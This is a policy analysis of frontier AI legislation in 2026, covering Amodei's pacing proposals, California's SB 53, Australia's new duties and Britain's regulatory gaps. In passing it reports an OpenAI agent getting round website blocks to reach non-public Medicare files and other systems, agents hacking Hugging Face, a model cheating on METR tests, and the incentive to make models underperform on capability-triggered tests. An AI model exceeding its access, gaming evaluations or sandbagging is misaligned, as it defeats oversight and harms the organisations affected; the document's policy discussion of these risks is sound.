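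They don't, and Anthropic has slowed down somewhat. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the law should require much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic already does, drawing on that essay and on Parekh's commentary on it, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

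| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes redacted risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block release and training | Has agreed to an independent assessment by METR |
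| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model may help to build the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Has delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

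The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and attributes the shorter one to pressure from investors and rivals. A rough calculation shows how quickly a company that waited alone would fall behind. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a company that stood still while its rivals carried on would be behind by about 9% after 14 days, 46% after 60 days and 77% after 90 days. These are upper limits, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

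Amodei also believes in what he calls a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts better staff and its rivals then copy it. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. This competition could spread practices whose burden is small compared with the benefit of the staff they attract. It is less likely to spread a three-month delay, because a company that delays could lose its lead. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them under pressure.

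Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. His reasoning holds even if one suspects his motive because Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to wait too. If each company would accept a delay only when the others do, asking each to volunteer won't produce one. An agreement among the companies might, and they signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. But an accord without penalties leaves each signatory unsure whether the others will keep to it. As Amodei put it in a passage quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

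### Would a rule do more good than harm?

The leading companies increasingly favor some binding rule. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory risk reports and independent evaluation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse unsafe releases. By November he wanted that power to cover training inside the company too. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that by July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. They agreed on independent testing but not on the federal government's role in it.

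Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release "under the rule of law". It would also limit automated AI research more strictly as the systems become more autonomous. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

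Competitors might agree because the danger is obvious to people inside the industry, or because the largest companies have found a rule that suits all of them. Sacks believes the second explanation.

**Protection of large firms.** Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep others out. The argument is that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by August 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million.

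Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports usually exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. That answers Sacks for most start-ups, but not for a challenger that is about to reach the threshold and would suddenly face the full cost of compliance. Exempt models may also be dangerous, including smaller ones that anyone can download and modify. If a law relies on a single size threshold, raising it gives large firms less protection from competitors but exempts more models that may be dangerous.

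Kahn points out more generally that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains can comply with food safety rules more easily. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But frontier AI developers, unlike restaurants, need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that cost probably does more than any proposed law to keep newcomers out.

To keep rules from going out of date, the Tony Blair Institute proposes leaving technical details such as thresholds and test methods to expert bodies, an approach similar to the EU's code of practice. But legislators then vote for a rule without knowing how strict it will become, and an agency under political pressure can quietly weaken it.

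A binding rule could lead to more deaths by delaying AI's medical benefits. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, a rule that postponed this by 75 days would result in about 1.2 million additional deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.015 percentage points. But if the worst realistic catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely.

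People who disagree about a speed limit may therefore agree on how likely a disaster is but disagree about how bad it could get. The example probably overstates the harm from Amodei's proposal, because a company could use its newest model for medical research during the wait. But it could understate the harm, because the waits before each new generation would add up. A duty to report incidents would cause almost no delay.

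**Development moving abroad.** Sacks warned that an AI regulator, or "a DMV for AI" (the Department of Motor Vehicles, known in America for long queues), would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he argued similarly against restricting access to the most advanced American models. Kahn replies that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Chinese companies are therefore regulated too, but a labelling law doesn't slow down model training.

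A company can't easily escape a rule by moving if the rule applies to anyone who sells in a large market. Competition from China is harder to deal with. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If every generation of models were delayed by the full two to three months and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would last two or three generations. Amodei shares this concern, and it is part of why he opposes a general pause. He would combine the speed limit with export controls on chips and an attempt to agree on safety measures with China. The case for slowing development thus depends partly on foreign policy, whereas a duty to report or accept inspection would reduce the American lead only slightly.

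### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on estimates of AI catastrophe, make a broader case against restricting development in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable systems. That would give people time to notice problems and respond. They doubt that governments could keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long, and they worry that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society more fragile when one of them failed.

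They would rather make society more resilient. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, for instance, better email filters help no matter which model the criminals used. Repairing software before attackers find its flaws has the same advantage. Anthropic said in November that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. Such measures also protect against the misuse of open-weight models.

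The containment failures are a problem for this view because slow adoption protects the public only from harm caused by widespread use, and these models attacked real organisations before anyone had adopted them. Some harms also leave little time to respond. A bank can install a software update overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

A law on frontier models can still support resilience. Microsoft wants governments and companies to use the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers might target. With a compulsory test before release, defenders would learn what to prepare for and have more of that time, which in hacking may be only a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that reduce uncertainty about AI, so they mainly object to limits on developing or releasing models, not to measures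 that gather evidence.

### Rules that wait for a measured capability

A compromise is to pass a law now but have its restrictions take effect only when a test shows that a model has a particular capability. The restrictions burden no one unless the capability appears, and if it does, the government doesn't have to start drafting a law in an emergency. Amodei's pacing proposal works this way, and Microsoft wants legislation to establish the necessary powers in advance.

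The compromise relies heavily on measurement, and above all on timing. Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete hacking tasks of length H. Let T be the number of months between a model's crossing the trigger and the moment protections are ready, and d the doubling time for task length. The trigger has to be no higher than

H × 2^(−T/d)

Suppose H is 100 hours. Testers examine models every three months and need two months to evaluate them, and companies then need four months to install protections, so T could be as long as nine months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger has to be about 18 hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the trigger would have to be about 3 hours, and companies would correctly complain that the rule restricted models far short of the danger. Choosing the trigger therefore still involves the evidence dilemma.

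An 18-hour trigger would also have been hard to apply in 2026, because METR could not reliably measure horizons that long. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been below the trigger or far above it, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. A law has to specify whether the restrictions apply when the result is unclear. A model that cheated would escape them if they did not, while applying them would give developers a strong reason to build models that testers can measure.

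A trigger also changes what companies want from a test. They normally want high scores, which attract customers. If a high score brought restrictions, they would gain from low ones, and might train a model to do badly or limit the computing power it can use during the test. A regulator would have to guard against both.

Then someone has to decide what to measure. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. A trigger based on breaking into simulated networks would not have detected this ability. A general measure would miss fewer unexpected abilities. Parekh mentions an OpenAI metric based on perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. But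 progress in predicting text is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

The United States already has a trigger based on a model's hacking ability, under an executive order of June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model above a classified threshold counts as "covered", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they share the model with trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors.

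Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass it, but a company facing a legal restriction would want to know whether the result was right. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standard while government agencies keep the final decision. A binding scheme would almost certainly need something similar, because a court could hardly review a threshold that only one official understood.

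A capability-triggered law therefore has to bind developers before the capability appears. Testers would need regular access to the models companies use internally. Khan notes that OpenAI's June proposal would also have the US testing centre measure recursive self-improvement, which would require companies' internal records. Casper and colleagues would count these duties as process regulation, which they think governments can justify on today's evidence. Only the restrictions on training and release would depend on the test results.

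## California and Australia: reports followed by legislation

California has a frontier AI law that consists almost entirely of process regulation, and Australia has promised one that may go further. Both governments received an official report shortly before acting, but California's report shaped its law much more than Australia's review shaped the duties announced there.

### The veto of SB 1047

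In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

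Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

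That month Newsom commissioned a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The request helped him politically by showing supporters of regulation that he still took the risks seriously. It also made a second veto harder, because it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

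### The experts' argument

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles, which it summed up as "trust but verify". The draft appeared in March 2025 and the final text on 17 June. Reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Bommasani and colleagues start with what counts as evidence. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so they also accept simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Historical comparisons, however, are easy to choose selectively. For example, the report uses the early internet to show that first design choices are hard to reverse, which is a reason both to build in safety early and to avoid passing a bad law in a hurry.

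Bommasani argued in 2024 that highly committal policy needs a high standard of evidence. The California report is compatible with that view because it mainly recommends ways to produce evidence. The report found that the industry had no settled norms for disclosure and was opaque about how companies acquire data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test them before release, and what happens after release. This supports the premise that voluntary practice is not enough, at least for informing the public.

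The report recommends independent checks because a company can publish a flattering account of its own safety work. Its proposals would give outside evaluators a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing a model in good faith, and would protect employees who revealed problems from retaliation. Developers would also report harmful events after release, because no safety policy prevents every failure. Bommasani and colleagues thought existing authorities could deal with many of the problems that developers reported, so the state might not always need new AI-specific powers.

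The last principle in The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concerns who has to comply. Computing power and number of users are both imperfect measures of danger, but a law has to draw the line somewhere. The report advises lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing a threshold, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. This only partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 could miss small but dangerous models, because nobody has a reliable way to identify such a model before testing it.

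The report also contains some of the trajectory analysis Newsom wanted. It concludes that the evidence that AI could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown even since the March draft. It notes that experts disagree about the probability of disaster and gives no estimate of its own.

### What SB 53 took up

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added duties on transparency and incident reporting and said he had based them on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

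| Principle in the report | What SB 53 requires | What SB 53 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A published safety framework from each large developer, and a report with every new frontier model | Sources of training data, which another California law covers |
| Independent checks | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | Any duty to use evaluators, and a safe harbour for them |
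| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Contractors and most other employees |
| Incident reporting | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| Suitable thresholds | Coverage above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers that earn over $500 million a year | Automatic updates; a state department recommends changes each year |

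The law implements the "trust" part of the report more fully than the "verify" part. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But no state body has a right to test a model, so the attorney general would probably depend on employees, journalists or the developer's own documents to discover a breach.

SB 53 goes further than the report by allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation. Bommasani and colleagues did not propose a particular fine. A company with Anthropic's revenue earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A company of that size would worry more about the bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

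The other addition may matter more: large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models that help to automate AI research. A summary written by the developer falls far short of an inspection, but it gives the state some information before release.

The new law is less demanding than SB 1047. It does not ban unsafe releases or require a shutdown mechanism or annual audits. The report therefore did not persuade Newsom to accept the kind of bill he had vetoed, but it helped the law's supporters identify the parts he could sign.

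### The law's first year

The fullest study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a 13-author Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November 2026. It presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lawmakers can use that evidence to write better rules later. This approach limits the damage from a mistaken rule, but it leaves the public with little protection if a company discloses a serious danger and carries on.

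The Carnegie group found that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become documented problems. Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed databases without permission. The group calls the law a critical first step and says more should follow. California still needs more people and organisations able to assess models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates its own development. The state also has to settle basic questions, including how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

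It was written to guide officials as they implement the law, so its approval is mostly a judgement about the law's design and does not establish that SB 53 has made companies safer. The group also has ties to its subject. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the 2025 one. Cuéllar, who helped to lead the 2025 report, has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers. Another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

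Ziosi et al. credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 probably did influence their final form, but the 2025 report had already noted that both states were considering bills that combined published safety plans with annual outside audits, so the idea did not come from California.

The law's definitions help explain the concern about incident information. SB 53 covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into a foreign government's website and hurt nobody would probably not be covered.

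### Australia's abandoned guardrails

An OpenAI agent did that in June 2026, and Australia responded by promising binding rules. In September 2024, its government had already proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight and assessments of whether a system met the rules. It proposed to treat general-purpose models as high-risk because nobody can foresee all their uses. One option it considered was a dedicated AI law.

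A Senate committee supported that option two months later. The main one of the committee's 13 recommendations was a dedicated, economy-wide law that would expressly cover general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

The government then changed direction. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws. Ministers had just announced an Australian AI Safety Institute to evaluate new AI capabilities and share information (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the final report, and the clear official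 recommendation to legislate had still not produced a law.

The next change came before anyone in government knew about the breach. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards in a speech that Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a "significant policy pivot". The accompanying release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, deals mostly with data centres and copyright, and mentions safety only briefly. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, for instance, and artists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. But Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains that the government also committed to a law, expected in early 2027, and created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to design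 the standards.

Both houses of Parliament had also voted on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026).

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's universal health system, and reached files that were not public. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the data described groups rather than individual patients and have since been made public. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details. Some news reports describe the breach as the hacking of a Medicare database, which makes it sound more harmful than it was.

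The agent also reached three other government systems that month, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the company wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and conceded that it should have responded better.

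A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay, because it would normally run from the date OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn of it, depending on when in August it found out. Under a 15-day limit like California's, OpenAI would have reported about a month late if it learned of the breach on 1 August, but roughly on time if it learned on 31 August. Detecting breaches sooner requires better monitoring. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly.

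The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in November it was also still unclear whether anyone had broken the law. Criminal laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to gain access without permission, but here a model gained access without anyone telling it to break in.

### The rapid review

The government published PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a review on 24 September. PM&C had to judge whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing could cope with a cyber incident involving AI. The terms listed five subjects for recommendations:

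- what AI companies and others should report, when and to whom
- how government agencies share information and pass problems upwards
- how AI companies should cooperate during an incident
- whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents
- how departments can protect their own networks

PM&C worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The review took less than seven weeks and was carried out by people with access to the facts, but it was internal, not independent. Services Australia, for example, was helping to examine an incident in which the agent had reached Services Australia's own data and OpenAI had sent it the first warning.

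PM&C criticised the government anyway, finding that incident procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed for an AI system that breaks in without a hostile person behind it. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in kind, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough. PM&C also judged OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method, and warned that more incidents were likely. It concluded that regulation should make the incentives for safety as strong as the commercial incentives to develop AI quickly.

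The recommendations on new legal duties are more cautious than that conclusion. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider" compulsory reporting by a deadline, and Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports, including of near misses. One option is a protection like the existing one that limits how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider changes to the criminal law. By accepting these recommendations, the government agreed only to consider such steps.

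Two recommendations concern Australia's influence over the companies. The first is for closer exchanges with developers, including secondments and work with OpenAI's Australian taskforce. The second is for the government to gain leverage over developers by continuing to encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia. This could also give the companies leverage over the government, because a government that wants a company's investment may hesitate to punish it. OpenAI is already involved in building a large data centre near Sydney.

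### A criminal offence for developers

The review's most unusual idea is a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a model caused harm and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Australia already uses this approach for foreign bribery, where a company can be liable for a bribe paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

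Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke defended the idea with a comparison to guns, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wanted criminal liability for the people in charge, arguing that AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. That is a reasonable objection to fines as small as California's, but a weaker one to fines set as a share of worldwide turnover, which grow with the company.

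Much would depend on what counts as reasonable steps. If most developers test models with poor isolation from the internet, a company could argue that it followed common practice. A court would need a standard from outside the industry, which the proposed safety standards might supply. The offence might also discourage openness, since a company that reports a breach could be giving prosecutors their first evidence. Recommendations 4 and 8 are therefore in tension. Legislators could protect the report itself while letting prosecutors use evidence they obtained separately.

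The government has not said what form any change would take. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June breach.

### Six duties and a regulator

Albanese released the recommendations on 10 November and announced a new regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The table compares these duties with Australia's earlier proposal and California's law.

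| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest guardrail proposed in 2024 | Closest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls throughout development and deployment | Protect AI systems and govern data | Describe in the framework how the company secures its models' weights |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Run a risk management process | Assess catastrophic risks and follow the framework |
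| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | None of the ten | Report the most serious incidents within 15 days |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Keep records and undergo assessment | Disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Publish an accountability process | Publish a framework |
| Respond to updated standards as technology changes | None of the ten | Review the framework every year |

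Four of the six duties roughly match parts of the 2024 plan, which the government had dropped less than a year earlier. That plan covered many more businesses, including those that used AI in high-risk settings without developing it, while the new duties apply only to frontier developers. Incident notification is the main addition and the clearest effect of the breach on the policy.

The Australian government has not yet established its AI safety regulator, although So (2026) writes in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that it has. Legislation will create the regulator, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), but that legislation does not exist yet. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters reported that the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. That fits the July timetable, but EconoTimes points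 out that the November announcement gave no date and promised further consultation first.

Albanese called the penalties significant, and they will include fines, but the government has not said how large the fines will be or published an estimate of what compliance would cost. Officials describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models available, which is too vague for a company near the frontier to tell whether it is covered.

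One strength of the proposed duties is that they cover every stage of development, so they should apply to unreleased models such as the one that entered the portal. The EU's research exemption leaves it uncertain whether its rules cover such models. But Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed rules. OpenAI would probably have breached a duty of rapid notification. It is harder to say whether the company would have breached the duty to maintain security controls, because a model can escape from controls that a regulator would have considered adequate.

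Enforcement is another difficulty. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the frontier supply chain, with companies training models there. Access to customers also gives a government leverage, but Australia's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer that objected to a strict rule might find it easier to leave. OpenAI has shown no sign of leaving. It offered to help draft the legislation, and Kwon had said the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

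### The parliamentary committee's part

Albanese also received advice from the Joint Select Committee, which sent him an early letter on 12 October recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

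These proposals were firmer than PM&C's and came four weeks before the announcement. The duty to allow independent evaluation more likely came from them than from the review's known recommendations. The final wording is weaker, though, because it does not place anyone inside a company.

The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the committee's letter and that one senator worried about interference. If the accusation is true, the letter is weaker evidence of pressure from Parliament, because ministers may have approved its contents.

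The committee published its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. The report covers a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supports training frontier models in Australia but wants conditions on the companies that do it (summarized in Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). The report came too late to influence the six duties, but it could still affect the bill.

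### How much the reports mattered

California legislators had already passed a bill with safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the experts wrote their report. The report gave Newsom a reason to accept these measures without the restrictions he disliked. The timing of Wiener's July amendments is good evidence that the report influenced the text of SB 53. Its influence on Newsom's decision to sign is harder to determine, because SB 53 was also much easier to sign than the earlier bill. Anthropic supported it, and the largest developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks.

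In Australia the decision to legislate on AI also came before the report. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new duties as a response to the breach. That is right about the safety duties, but in July the government had promised an AI law for other reasons. The breach gave it grounds to add frontier safety to a bill about power supplies and copyright, even though the direct harm was minor. This was probably because the story was easy to understand. A foreign company's AI had entered a government website, and the company had taken three months to disclose it.

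PM&C's review contributed most on matters that got less attention. It found that agencies lacked a procedure for incidents of this kind, which news coverage alone would not have revealed, and the possible criminal offence needed legal work. But the review recommended only that the government consider compulsory reporting, and the government promised it on the day it released that recommendation, so ministers had evidently gone further than the review before the public could read it.

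Neither government has announced a power to block the release of a dangerous model. In California, the experts focused on producing evidence, and the governor had already vetoed a ban on unsafe releases. In Australia, the regulator could punish a company for breaking the standards, but the published duties would not let it stop a model that met the standards and still proved dangerous in tests.

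## Britain and the US government: reports without a frontier AI law

Britain and the US government have commissioned at least as much assessment of frontier AI as California and Australia, but neither has passed a frontier AI law. British ministers have said since 2024 that they intend to legislate for the most powerful models, yet they have introduced no bill, as Heaton (2026) points out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. President Trump opposes a federal statute.

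### Testing by agreement

AISI tests unreleased models with their developers' permission, and the developers decide what to do about the results. They can also give AISI things that ordinary customers can't get, such as a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

Much of what the British government knows about frontier AI comes from this arrangement, including AISI's trend data and the cyber results that its directors cited in their November letter to Burnham. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham calls the institute "a global asset" and credits Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. With support from both parties, AISI would probably survive a change of government.

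The arrangement works less well when a developer's interests differ from the government's. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI, and a developer that disagrees with AISI's assessment can release the model anyway.

AISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies it criticises. If a finding delays a launch, the company has a reason to share its next model later, or not at all. AISI still disclosed in its trends report that it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But it didn't name the models, so no company had to answer for a particular weakness.

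MPs began to question the voluntary approach after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public body that funds research. Such ties matter more when access to models depends on companies' goodwill, because outsiders can't tell whether officials are asking a company for as much as they should.

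The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible without committing the government to any action.

### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth* makes the fullest British case that assessment isn't enough. As part of that case, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. This argument holds even if companies aren't reckless, because a developer may be right that its model is safe and still have no authority to accept the risk for the people who would suffer if it were wrong.

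Ministers might also err by being too cautious, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for allowing a useful model. One answer is to define the grounds for refusal in law. The lack of such a definition is the first of the committee's ten gaps.

The table's middle column gives a likely remedy for each gap, inferred from the gap rather than taken from the committee's recommendations. The last column gives the closest rule or proposal elsewhere.

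| Gap | Likely remedy | Closest rule or proposal elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined harms and risk thresholds | A legal definition of unacceptable risk | California's definition of catastrophic risk |
| No statutory access to models | A power to demand a model for testing | The European Commission's power to evaluate models |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Compulsory checks by outsiders | Australia's planned duty to allow independent evaluation |
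| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Duties that begin before release | Australia's planned security duties throughout development |
| No safety evidence before release | A duty to show the evidence first | The EU's duty to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A deadline for reports | California's reporting deadlines |
| No power to halt deployment | A regulator that can stop a release | The Commission's power to make a provider withdraw a model |
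| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A stricter test before a developer publishes a model's weights | Gladstone AI's proposal that the United States consider a ban |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A right to claim compensation from developers | The offence of failing to prevent harm that Australia is considering, though it would not itself compensate victims |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation | California's protection for staff who work on serious safety risks |

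California or the EU already has a rule that at least partly addresses six of the ten, so Parliament would not have to invent most of the remedies. Reporting deadlines and whistleblower protection would be the easiest to copy because they don't require anyone to agree on how dangerous AI is. Defining unacceptable risk would be much harder. Rough's (2026) House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety*, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

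A right to test models would achieve little if the regulator could not halt their release, which is also the weakness of the federal test that OpenAI proposed. A regulator that could halt a release but had no right to test would depend on the developer's evidence. Neither power would help much with an open-weight model unless the regulator checked it before the developer published the weights.

The committee doubts that any one approach will work. It suggests combining five:

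- targeted laws against known risks
- a general duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are violated
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

A general duty would cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, while a targeted law would make it clearer to companies what they must do. Criminal penalties for misuse would not cover an accident such as the Medicare portal breach, where nobody asked the model to break in. Having all five would leave fewer gaps, but several regulators could then pursue a company over the same incident. The committee therefore wants ministers to explain how existing and new laws would work together.

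It also makes an economic case for regulation. The OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Using the top of that range, the committee puts the gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range would give about £12 billion a year. The committee argues that people will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that the summer's incidents damaged that trust. This is plausible, but the estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on regulation. A law that delayed useful models could also reduce the gain.

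Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour, the governing party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. Ministers have until 18 January 2027 to reply.

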